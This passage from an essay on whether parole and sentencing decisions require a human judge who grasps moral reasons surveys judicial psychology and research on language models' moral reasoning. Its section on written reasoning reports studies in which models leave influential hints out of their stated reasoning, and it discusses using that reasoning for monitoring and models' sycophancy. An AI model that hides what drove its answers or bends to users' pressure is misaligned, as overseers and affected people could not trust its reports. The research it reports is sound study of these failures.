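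A prisoner could meet the same behaviour at a hearing. Suppose she proves that she has work arranged, and the board member drops his point about work but still refuses her. Work may never have been his reason, or he may doubt that the job will last, in which case his stated reason was genuine but her evidence did not convince him. She could find out only by asking him more questions.

The most famous evidence about real judges is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on requests for parole, that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. The researchers suggested that mentally tired judges fall back on refusal as the easier choice.

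The same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases were not heard in random order. The board usually heard prisoners without lawyers last within a session, and these prisoners tended to do worse at any hour. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to argue that the effect was at least much smaller than it looked. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would end most sessions with refusals, even if hunger and tiredness never changed a decision.

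If some of the effect is real, an influence that no judge would cite in an opinion changed the results of some cases. The stated reasons could still be true. A tired judge might refuse a prisoner parole because she got into a fight in prison, and truthfully say so, although he would have given the fight less weight an hour earlier. His explanation would then be incomplete. The study compared outcomes with the time of day, so it cannot show what any particular judge was thinking.

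Together, these findings cast doubt on the idea that people can know through introspection why they made a decision. They cast less doubt on the idea that people decide for reasons. They do not show how often careful judges misstate their reasons, because only one of the studies observed judges at work, and it did not examine their explanations.

### Primo v. Turner

Cox argues that choosing better judges would not be enough to avoid the problem, because even a judge who knows exactly why he decided as he did, and behaves as well as possible, will sometimes have to leave his real reasons out of his opinion.

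In her invented case, a cybersecurity researcher called Turner sees an empty self-driving car speeding towards a junction where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner knows of a software flaw that lets her force the car to the right, but a cyclist called Primo is riding there. She uses the flaw, and the car hits Primo instead of the students. Primo sues her. Turner asks the court to dismiss the case on the grounds of public necessity, a defence for people who harm someone to prevent a public disaster.

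The judge, Hugh Mann, is torn between two theories of what judges ought to do. On one theory, the defence of public necessity does not excuse a person from paying damages if she used someone merely as a means of saving others, so he should rule for Primo. On the other, he should rule for Turner because established law makes public necessity a complete defence. On both theories, the case is obvious and the wrong ruling would be a serious mistake. He thinks each theory is 50 per cent likely to be right, and nothing he knows favours either ruling, so it is rational for him to flip a coin. He flips one, and it comes up for Turner.

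He must now write an opinion, and he could either give only the standard legal reasons for Turner's side or add that he flipped a coin. Cox treats these as two different rulings, because a ruling includes its reasons.

| Ruling | If the first theory is right (50%) | If the second theory is right (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, with the standard reasons | Obviously wrong | Right |
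| For Turner, mentioning the coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The standard opinion has an even chance of being right, while the candid one has none. Under the second theory, a judge can rightly decide for Turner because the law is clear, but not because the case was so hard that he left it to a coin. A judge who is trying to do what he ought will therefore write the standard opinion. It will justify the ruling, possibly very well, without mentioning that a coin settled it.

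Judge Mann flipped a coin only after considering everything and getting no further, whereas the judge who decided bail by coin flip did so instead of considering the defendant. Judge Mann could also break the tie more respectably, for example by asking which party can better afford the loss. Cox argues that disclosing that method would be just as self-defeating. On the first theory, it would suggest that people may use a cyclist's body as a means if he has good insurance. On the second, it would muddle a simple legal rule.

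### How far the argument reaches

An exactly even split is rare, but Cox says her point also holds for uneven ones. That depends on what the judge bases the ruling on. Suppose Judge Mann is 70 per cent confident in the second theory and considers both possible mistakes equally bad. He rules for Turner because he thinks the law probably gives her a complete defence, and he writes in his opinion that it does. He has overstated his confidence but given his actual reason for the ruling.

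The gap is much wider if the stakes differ. Suppose he is 70 per cent confident in the first theory, which favours Primo. Wrongly ruling for Turner would have a seriousness of 1 on that theory, but wrongly ruling for Primo would have a seriousness of 10 on the other, because it would unsettle the law for everyone. The expected seriousness is then 0.7 (0.7 × 1) if he rules for Turner and 3 (0.3 × 10) if he rules for Primo. A judge who minimises expected seriousness rules for Turner and writes an opinion based on a theory he thinks is probably false. This is a more troubling failure of alignment than the coin, and it can happen without a tie. Like the one about Beth's parole, though, this calculation assumes that seriousness can be measured on the same scale under both theories.

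Cox accepts that judges sometimes admit uncertainty. In a 1964 obscenity case, Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court wrote that he knew hard-core pornography when he saw it, a remark he later regretted. She thinks such candour has drawbacks for the judge, and that it is irrational for a judge to accept them in a case like Judge Mann's.

This depends on the candid opinion being worse under both theories, which Cox builds into the example. Many people think judges have a duty to be candid. If Judge Mann gave some weight to a theory under which an honest opinion for Turner is better than a polished one, the candid opinion would no longer be worse under every theory. Cox replies that theories of judging are not infinitely flexible, so there will still be some cases in which disclosure is worse under every theory the judge takes seriously. That seems right, but it doesn't show that such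 cases are common.

A judge can also report his own doubts without calling the law doubtful. Judge Mann could write that public necessity is a complete defence and add that he found the question difficult. Cox could reply that this admission invites people to doubt the ruling, and courts do have reason to worry about that when their opinions guide later cases. A parole board usually has less reason to worry. If a board member told the prisoner that he was unsure how much her childhood conviction should count and had decided to err on the side of public safety, he would not unsettle any legal doctrine, and she would know what to argue at her next hearing.

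Easy cases raise a different difficulty, because a judge's opinion will not reveal which theory she holds if every theory she takes seriously supports the same result. A board member who thinks prison exists to protect the public and another who thinks prisoners should suffer might refuse the same dangerous applicant in the same words. Their disagreement would show only if a harmless old man applied. Cox compares this to not knowing what objective a machine has learned until it does something unexpected.

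The argument is mainly about alignment, and it doesn't refute most of what the claim says about grasping reasons. Judge Mann understands why it counts against Turner that she used Primo's body to stop the car, and why it counts for her that she saved a van full of people, and he finds the case hard because he understands both. Still, he doesn't know which ruling is right, so he can hardly understand why it is right. If the claim requires understanding how all the reasons balance, he fails that part too, and so will any honest judge in a hard enough case. A supporter of the claim should therefore require the judge to grasp each of the important considerations and seriously try to weigh them, but not to succeed every time.

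The failure of alignment hides another difference between Judge Mann and an inscrutable system. He knows about the coin, so he could tell a higher court or a close friend what settled the case if asked, though he might have good reason not to. When nobody can follow how a network works, there may be no one who can say what settled the case.

### Juries

Juries decide some of the gravest cases, usually without giving reasons. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether this is fair in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet, who was tried with seven others, of murdering a government minister and attempting to murder the minister's partner. He received a 20-year prison sentence. The presiding judge had put 32 questions to the jury, four of them about Taxquet, and the jurors answered each with only yes or no.

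The Court held that a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the defendant and the public must be able to understand the verdict, as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions. Directions from the judge, precise questions to the jury and a proper appeal can help make a verdict understandable. In Taxquet's case, the questions were too brief and general to show which evidence had persuaded the jurors that he took part, and he could not appeal on the facts. The Court unanimously found that Belgium had violated his right to a fair trial. In 2011 it rejected a complaint about unreasoned jury verdicts in Scotland because the safeguards there were sufficient.

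A defendant can understand a verdict in this sense without anyone telling her what the jurors thought. If the judge tells them to convict only when they are sure that she took the money and was not acting under threats, and they convict, she knows that they rejected her defence about the threats, but not why. One juror may have disbelieved her brother's testimony, while another believed him but thought the threats too mild. The directions and the verdict show what would justify the conviction, but not the jurors' actual reasons for it.

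A jury verdict given without reasons does not satisfy the claim as it stands, even if every juror understood the case perfectly. Supporters of the claim can accept this and call juries a justified exception because they contribute to democracy or protect people against the state. Or they can reply that jurors mostly settle facts, while the moral reasons come from the law and from the judge, who often explains the sentence. This reply works when jurors decide who fired a gun, but it fails when they must decide whether a defendant acted dishonestly or used reasonable force, since these are partly moral questions.

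She could also argue that the court as a whole explains the verdict. But if an institution can explain a conviction without anyone knowing why the jurors voted for it, a parole agency could also claim to explain a decision without anyone knowing why its software produced it.

### A judge who can answer

If the claim requires a judge who always gives true and complete reasons, juries do not satisfy it. Rational judges also fail to satisfy it in some hard cases, and ordinary judges may fail more often than they know. Supporters could keep this version of the claim as an ideal, but they could not use it to favor human judges over machines without first showing that humans come closer to meeting it.

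A more modest version of the claim requires a judge who the prisoner can ask for reasons, who answers as honestly as he can, and who may change his mind when she replies. He doesn't need perfect insight into himself, because even a mistaken answer gives her a stated reason to hold him to. If he says he refused to release her because she has no work, and she shows him a signed job offer from a bakery, he has to release her, give another reason that she can also challenge, or admit that work was not his reason.

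Some philosophers answer the double standard objection in a similar way. They argue that people who give reasons for a decision often adjust how they think and act afterwards to match what they said, so a reason that began as a guess about oneself can come to guide later decisions. Later work on choice blindness offers some support. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported that people who accepted a false version of their own political answers shifted their views towards it, and part of the shift remained a week later. The shift was larger when the researchers had asked them to argue for the false answer.

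This evidence suggests that people who give a reason can come to act on it later, but also that they can talk themselves into a view they never had good grounds for. A board member who disliked the prisoner's manner but gave her lack of work as his reason might come to believe sincerely that work was his concern all along. That would help her if she found a job, but if she could not, his invented reason might keep her in prison for another year.

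Being able to answer questions is therefore not enough, since the Swedish volunteers answered fluently about opinions they did not hold. The prisoner's reply must be able to change the result, and someone else should be able to check whether the judge applies the reasons he gave her to other applicants. Without that check, a judge with a hidden motive could keep finding respectable objections to any evidence she brought.

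The modest version also requires that she hear the reasons before the decision is final. A thoughtful letter that arrives after the board has closed her file explains the decision, but its writer can no longer be moved by what she says. A board that told her its provisional reasons at the hearing and let her answer them before deciding would do better, even if its final letter were shorter and less well written.

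## Whether AI systems meet the standard

The claim gives the prisoner a right to a human judge only if no machine the board could use can grasp and explain moral reasons. Véliz, Sparrow and others defend this premise with philosophical arguments. But if grasping moral reasons consists of having abilities like those on Hills's list, whether a system can do so is a question of fact about that system, and the answer may differ between the clerk's form and the language model that wrote the four-page opinion.

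The form, like COMPAS, states no reasons and has none of the abilities Hills describes, so it fails on any account of what it means to grasp a reason. If a language model turned the score into a considerate letter, it would only add a justification after the decision had been made. A language model that decides the case itself is harder to dismiss, because it states reasons fluently and can answer questions about them.

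### Highly rated reasons

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether a person or GPT-4 had written each one. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly. However, the human evaluations came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

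*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The researchers had 900 people rate the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In the team's other study, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though by small margins. An early version of the paper, quoted in Scientific American, concluded that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning",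 but the published title refers only to perceived expertise.

These ratings don't show that GPT-4o grasped the reasons in its advice. The raters saw only the finished text, which the glib judge could also have written, and readers can be persuaded by a bad reason that is well put. Newspaper dilemmas are also easier to answer by imitation, since people have published advice about weddings, wills and difficult friends for generations. The ratings are more relevant to whether a model can explain moral reasons. If most readers find its explanations thoughtful, it doesn't fail the standard for lack of eloquence.

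Another common test compares a model's verdicts with those of ordinary people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes one that used two older OpenAI models, 940 people and 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. That tendency would matter to a parole board. But a person or model that disagrees with the average person may understand the case better, so this test doesn't measure a model's grasp of moral reasons either.

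MoReBench tests the reasons models give, using moral dilemmas with checklists, written by philosophers, of the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models' essays scored about 60 to 75 per cent against these lists. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the comparison was unfair because the philosophers were listing considerations while the models were writing essays. They had models write checklists too, and on 100 dilemmas the lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' items were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting those items raised the average score of 13 models' essays from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

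Noticing which facts matter is part of what Hills requires, so this is better evidence of grasp than popularity is. But a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), tiny by current standards, covered 81.2 per cent. Either spotting considerations is easy, or the test does not distinguish capable systems from crude ones. Language models also did the marking and the rewriting. A list of the considerations in the prisoner's case would not show how to weigh them, which is what the board has to decide. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

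Models seem to do less well when nobody has picked out the relevant facts for them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that use prepackaged stories with the moral features highlighted. Under favourable conditions, the models they tested reasoned at a human level or better, but had trouble finding what mattered among irrelevant details. The researchers also tested whether models notice that information is missing. Both skills matter in parole decisions, because files are full of irrelevant details and often leave out something important. If a prisoner plans to live in a sister's spare room, for example, a good board member might ask whether it is near the shop the prisoner robbed.

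In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in models' abductive moral reasoning. Abductive reasoning works backwards from what one already knows to the explanation that best fits it, so it is close to the ability Hills describes, to supply the reason after hearing only the conclusion. Developers have released many models since these two studies, so the weaknesses may have shrunk.

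On Hills's account, someone with some of the abilities has some understanding, so these results suggest that language models have at least some. Someone who thinks grasp requires experience or concern can accept every result and still deny that the models grasp anything, since a psychopath might also write an excellent checklist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if moral competence includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it.

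### Judging an appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges and a group of law students. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

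Sympathy influenced the judges, who were less bound by precedent. GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, much as the students had been. Tech.co's *Study* reports that the model followed precedent in over 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent, and that sympathy swayed the judges 65 per cent of the time. These are press figures. The last is hard to interpret because an experiment like this compares groups and does not measure whether any individual changed their mind. If each of the 31 judges decided one of the four versions, there were only about eight judges per version.

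Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes this tendency as deeply embedded in the tested model's architecture, but a few unsuccessful prompts are not enough to show that.

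Whether GPT-4o missed a moral reason depends on what made the defendant sympathetic. If he had shown real remorse, a judge might have had to consider it. If he merely seemed likeable, the model was right to ignore that, just as the board member should have ignored the woman's failure to look at him. A model that identifies a consideration and explains why the law excludes it also shows something like an understanding of a judge's role. Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges know when following precedent would be unjust. They may be right, but the experiment cannot distinguish that knowledge from favouritism.

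Language models are not always so strict. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models playing jurors were influenced by the emotion and remorse in defendants' statements, and by how well a defendant's background matched the juror's ideology. GPT-4o's strictness may therefore be partly due to the role it was playing. Even if grasp requires concern, this kind of behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model has it. Few people would conclude that the simulated jurors had begun to care about the defendants, and GPT-4o's strictness is likewise weak evidence that it lacked concern.

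*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a later experiment. Human judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This supports D'Amato's old suggestion that computers should start with such questions, but it is weak evidence about whether they can grasp moral reasons, because the rules already determined which considerations mattered.

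Posner still doubts that models will replace judges soon, partly because it is unclear whether the reasons they give actually motivated their decisions. In a close case, he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". This is a reason to want someone answerable for the decision, but not a reason to require that they understand moral reasons, since flipping a coin takes no such understanding.

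### Telling grasp from imitation

A model might produce good moral reasons only because it has learned to imitate people who had them. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, also points out that moral decisions depend on many considerations and that people around the world disagree about morality. They recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence. An adversarial test for parole might include a prisoner whose earlier conviction was fifteen years ago, when he was forty. A model that merely associated "fifteen" with leniency would discount the conviction.

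In an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where he works, Joshua May, one of the group, and his colleagues say proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Like Moor, they value competence as a sign of good performance, but a supporter of the claim could also use the same tests.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran tests of this kind on nine leading models, using three invented dilemmas. In one, a model providing technical support must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. The researchers wrote each story in five wordings that kept all the relevant facts the same, and at five levels of stakes. They ran each combination 100 times and did not assume that either choice was right. A model did well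 if:

1. rewording the story did not change its decisions;
2. raising the stakes moved its decisions in one direction or not at all;
3. it did not decide as if by tossing a coin;
4. it gave way when extra facts, added in separate runs, showed that everyone concerned wanted the same thing.

No model met all four conditions in all three stories. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and each model's largest change was over 50 points for eight of the nine models. The models responded better to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little, but only 2 per cent of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

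For someone who identifies grasp with abilities, failing the rewording test matters more than passing it. The clerk's form would pass perfectly because it takes no prose as input. But if the prisoner would have gone free had her sister offered "a spare room" instead of "a room to spare", something other than the offer decided her case. The evidence is still mixed, because the model that responded so well to the price of the upgrade also once shifted its decisions by 99 points. The shifts reported here are also worst cases, from only three stories.

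Libert and colleagues did not test people, whose judgements also respond to irrelevant things. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional but irrelevant material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, in the same directions that psychologists have found in people. It cites research suggesting that the smell of cinnamon rolls can affect human moral judgement, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds that framing and emotional salience also affect it. If people can still grasp moral reasons, grasping them must be compatible with some instability in judgement. A supporter of the claim has to say how much instability is acceptable and hold the parole board to the same limit.

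A model can also give different answers to exactly the same question. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. It said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and in most of the remaining cases it avoided a clear answer. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, said yes 99.2 per cent of the time.

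Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that reaches different decisions on different runs of the same case is a little like Judge Mann with his coin. But Judge Mann knew that the case was evenly balanced. A prisoner who receives a single confident opinion cannot know that the model might have released her on the next run, though the agency could find out by running her case a hundred times.

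Someone who thinks grasp requires experience may see this instability as a result of what the models lack. But their objection would remain even if developers made the models perfectly stable.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Newer systems called reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. If these steps accurately recorded how a model reached its decision, the model could give the aligned explanation that people often cannot.

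Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether models accurately report their reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their method, which Richard Young describes and also uses in *Lie to Me* (2026), is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

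Young tested 12 models that anyone can download on 498 questions, and examined 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these answers. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. When the hint was about what the user thought, the models acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

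A keyword count also found that the models mentioned the hint in their preliminary reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. The prisoner would normally receive only the final answer, so her letter might leave out something the model had mentioned in its reasoning. An agency could at least give her the reasoning as well.

These were exam questions with planted hints, but the problem also arises without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how a model may answer two contradictory questions the same way and give different arguments each time. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests, though not perfectly.

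*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a story from a different point of view, or asking for reasoning before the verdict, could change whom a model blamed, and that the model's explanations changed as well. The researchers conclude that the explanations are rationalizations that depend on the verdict. But an honest explanation should also change when the verdict does, so the change alone does not show that the explanations were false. The researchers acknowledge that a change in point of view can be morally relevant.

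Researchers at AI companies disagree about how far to rely on a model's written reasoning. The low figure for Claude came from the company that makes it. Young reports that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argue that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring models even if it does not exactly match what happens inside them. For that purpose, it only has to correlate with the behaviour the company wants to catch. This may be enough for a company checking many conversations, but the prisoner needs to know what decided her own case. Even if a model disclosed the hints it used nine times out of ten, she could not tell whether it had done so in her case.

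In one way, though, it is easier to find out what influenced a model than what influenced a person. An agency can resubmit the prisoner's file without the fight, or with her first conviction at twenty-five instead of fifteen, and see whether the result changes. Nobody can make a board member forget the fight and decide again. These tests don't rely on what the model writes about itself, although they might still miss a rule like the one about Aloysius.

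Suppose the tests confirmed that the fight and the lack of work led to the refusal, and that the model treated similar reasons similarly in other cases. Someone who identifies grasp with abilities would then have good grounds to accept the model's letter as an aligned explanation. Véliz could accept the same results but would say the model had responded to those facts without their mattering to it.

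### Answering the prisoner's reply

The more modest version of the claim depends more on how a judge responds to the prisoner's answer than on his self-knowledge. Language models change their answers when people argue with them, but not always because the argument is good. Young cites research in which five leading AI assistants consistently moved towards answers users suggested, a tendency known as sycophancy. A sycophantic model might release the prisoner when she produced her job offer from the bakery, but it might also release her if she only insisted that it was wrong, which would favour confident prisoners over those with strong cases.

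Libert and colleagues also found the opposite fault. In their story about a financial company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on giving a customer specific information about the company's data policies, even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. A model like this might not change its judgment of a prisoner even if the prisoner proved that a reason for it was mistaken.

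An agency could test a model for both faults with invented replies, only some of which should change the decision. To find out whether its human board members do better, it should give them the same test. Most research on models doesn't include this comparison.

### From a capable agent to a human one

On the abilities view, the evidence supports a limited version of the premise that machines lack what the claim requires. Several models state good reasons and respond to some of the right considerations, but researchers have not shown that any model does so reliably in cases like parole decisions. An agency that wants to replace its parole board has to show that the model it plans to use is reliable in this way, because the prisoner is the one who will suffer if the agency is wrong.

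The premise may also stop being true. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already have successors, and their results are weak evidence of how the next model will perform. *Generative Misinterpretation* describes language models as "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers", which leaves open that later ones could be. A legislature that reserved parole decisions for humans because machines fail these tests should therefore set a date for reviewing the rule. It should also ask whether the people making the decisions would pass the same tests.

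If a legislature thought that grasping moral reasons required experience or concern, it would have no reason to repeat these tests, because no score on them would show that a machine could feel. It would instead need evidence such as an accepted scientific account of which systems have experiences. Until it had such evidence, its case for human judges would depend on philosophical arguments about feeling.

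## Which decisions the claim covers, and whether human review satisfies it

A legislature that reserves some decisions for human beings has to list those decisions and say what the person making them must do. Including parking fines would take up officials' attention with people who hardly need it. A law that required only a signature would let an official decide a prisoner's case without opening her file.

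### Four tests of scope

A decision might fall under the claim because its consequences are grave, because the decider must answer a moral question, because the decider has special duties to the person (as a judge has to a defendant), or because the decision blames her. Many decisions have only some of these features.

| Decision | Grave consequences? | Open moral question? | Special duties to her? | Blame? |
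|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Sentence | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit refused because income is too high | Often | No | Yes | No |
| Benefit withdrawn for fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loan refused | Sometimes | Seldom | Few | No |
| Exam mark | Sometimes | No | Some | No |
| Parking fine | No | Seldom | Few | Hardly any |

Many proposals select decisions by how serious their consequences are. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), for example, lists credit, health care, employment, criminal justice and essential services as areas where humans should make the final decision or at least review it. But a decision can have serious consequences without requiring the decider to grasp any moral reasons. An exam mark may determine whether someone becomes a doctor, yet the examiner who marks her chemistry paper mainly needs to know chemistry.

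Huq discusses the International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. The organisation cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students from coursework, earlier results and data about their schools. A student could reasonably object that other people's results had affected her grade. An examiner who read her work and knew the subject would have answered that objection, even without any moral understanding.

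A test based on special duties identifies who owes the person something, but it doesn't exclude minor decisions, since a teacher has duties to the children whose spelling he marks. A test based on blame leaves out grave decisions, such as the one in the kidney patient's case.

A better way to sort the cases is to ask whether a moral question is still open. When an agency refuses a benefit because a woman earns too much, legislators have already decided how poor a claimant must be. A bank deciding on a loan mostly wants to know whether it will be repaid. But someone still has to decide whether a claimant who hid her earnings was dishonest or only frightened, and whether a prisoner's risk of robbing again justifies another year in prison. If the answer will also have grave consequences for the person being judged, that person has a use for a decider who grasps moral reasons. Special duties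 then determine who should decide, and the claim is weightier when the decision involves blame.

On this reading, the claim covers parole, sentencing and findings of fraud, but not most loans, marks or fines. People may still be entitled to reasons for the decisions it leaves out. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes that British lenders be required to give reasons for refusing credit, modelled on the American notices, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A borrower could use those reasons to correct a mistake even if nobody had thought about her case in moral terms.

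A moral question can also turn up in a case that did not seem to contain one. Suppose a driver overstays his parking ticket because he is helping a man who has collapsed, and later writes to contest the fine. Whoever reads his letter needs a little moral understanding, even though issuing the fine required none.

### Officials who apply rules

An official at a benefits agency rejects a sick man's appeal because it arrived a day late. He doesn't ask whether this is fair, since he must follow his handbook. If the claim covered every grave decision, we would have to say that this official wrongs the man, and that other officials wrong thousands of people a day by applying sensible deadlines and income limits, and few people would accept that.

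Mechanical rules also protect people, because an official who can make an exception for the sick man can also make one for his friends. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, borrows the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "essential paradox" for the requirement that judges, social workers and other front-line officials treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances.

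If the claim covers only open moral questions, the official doesn't violate it, because legislators have already decided what happens to late appeals. But legislators could then easily avoid the claim. Suppose they write the clerk's form into a statute, so that anyone who scores above 9 stays in prison by law. The prisoner's case then contains no open question, so she has no claim, even though nobody is treating her any better.

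A statute that released everyone after two-thirds of their sentence would also leave no questions open, yet it seems much less objectionable, perhaps because it doesn't claim to assess anyone. A supporter of the claim therefore has to argue that authorities must leave some questions open. The supporter might say that no list of facts drawn up in advance could settle whether keeping this woman in prison is still justified. That is plausible, but it is an argument about which rules are just, and the supporter needs it before saying which decisions the claim covers.

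The claim is worth little unless the decider can act on the reasons she grasps, as mandatory sentences show. Suppose a judge must impose ten years for a robbery, thinks two would be right, and tells the defendant exactly why. She grasps and explains the reasons well, but they make no difference to the sentence. If the defendant has a complaint, it is against the legislators. Human reviewers often have the formal authority to change a decision but not the power to do so in practice.

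### Five hundred more mistakes

Suppose that a parole agency has 10,000 cases to decide, that its board gets 20 per cent of them wrong, that a machine would get 15 per cent wrong, and that three in five mistakes are refusals. These numbers are invented.

| | Board | Machine | Extra mistakes by the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refusals | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| Mistaken releases | 800 | 600 | 200 |
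| All mistakes | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |

The board makes one more mistake than the machine for every 20 prisoners it judges. If each mistaken refusal adds a year in prison, the average prisoner serves about 11 more days than she would if the machine decided. In practice, 300 people each serve an extra year and most of the others lose nothing.

If the board members are careless, there are more extra mistakes for each prisoner who gets what the claim requires. If they use their understanding in only half of the cases, 5,000 prisoners get what the claim requires, with one extra mistake for every ten of them. An agency that wanted to defend its board would have to show that the members read the files.

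The calculation depends on being able to count mistakes, but nobody learns what the prisoners who stay in prison would have done if released. If the machine's advantage is in forecasting, the board could use its forecasts and still decide for itself how much risk is too much. Leaving the decision to the board might then add far fewer than 500 mistakes.

If the board still makes more mistakes than the machine, the claim doesn't specify how many more are acceptable. A supporter who would accept 50 extra mistakes might well refuse to accept 500. She should at least admit that prisoners bear most of the harm. A woman whom the board wrongly refuses has had her case understood, but she spends another year in prison when the machine might have released her.

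### Who may accept the price

One answer is to let each prisoner choose between the machine and the board. If 6,000 of the 10,000 chose the machine and the error rates stayed the same, the board would make 200 extra mistakes instead of 500. About 120 of these would be mistaken refusals, which fall on prisoners who knew the odds and preferred the board. The other 80 would be mistaken releases, and the shopkeepers robbed as a result would have had no say in the choice.

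A legislature can accept some risk on the shopkeepers' behalf, as it does when it sets a speed limit. Imposing the board on the 6,000 prisoners who wanted the machine would be harder to justify, because they would bear a greater risk of wrongful imprisonment for the sake of something meant to benefit them. The error rates might also change if prisoners could choose, because those who meant to lie about their plans would pick the board or the machine according to which seemed easier to fool.

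Her choice counts as a waiver only if she understands it and has a decent alternative. If she can have the machine decide her case next week or wait eighteen months for the board, choosing the machine mainly shows that she wants to go home.

A person can decline to use a human right without losing it, though human rights lawyers may resist waiver altogether. A defendant who pleads guilty, for example, gives up her trial on that charge but keeps her right to a trial on the next one. Such a waiver is therefore consistent with Yuval Shany's explanation, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, that human rights are inalienable, so nobody can lose them through status or conduct.

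Sentencing is different, because the community also has a stake in condemnation. In American federal courts, a defendant can choose to be tried by a judge instead of a jury only if the prosecution and the court agree. A legislature might similarly let prisoners waive a human parole board but require a human judge at sentencing, even if the defendant would prefer otherwise.

### Advice, approval and appeal

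Laws and agencies use the words "human review" for quite different arrangements, and only some of them could satisfy the claim.

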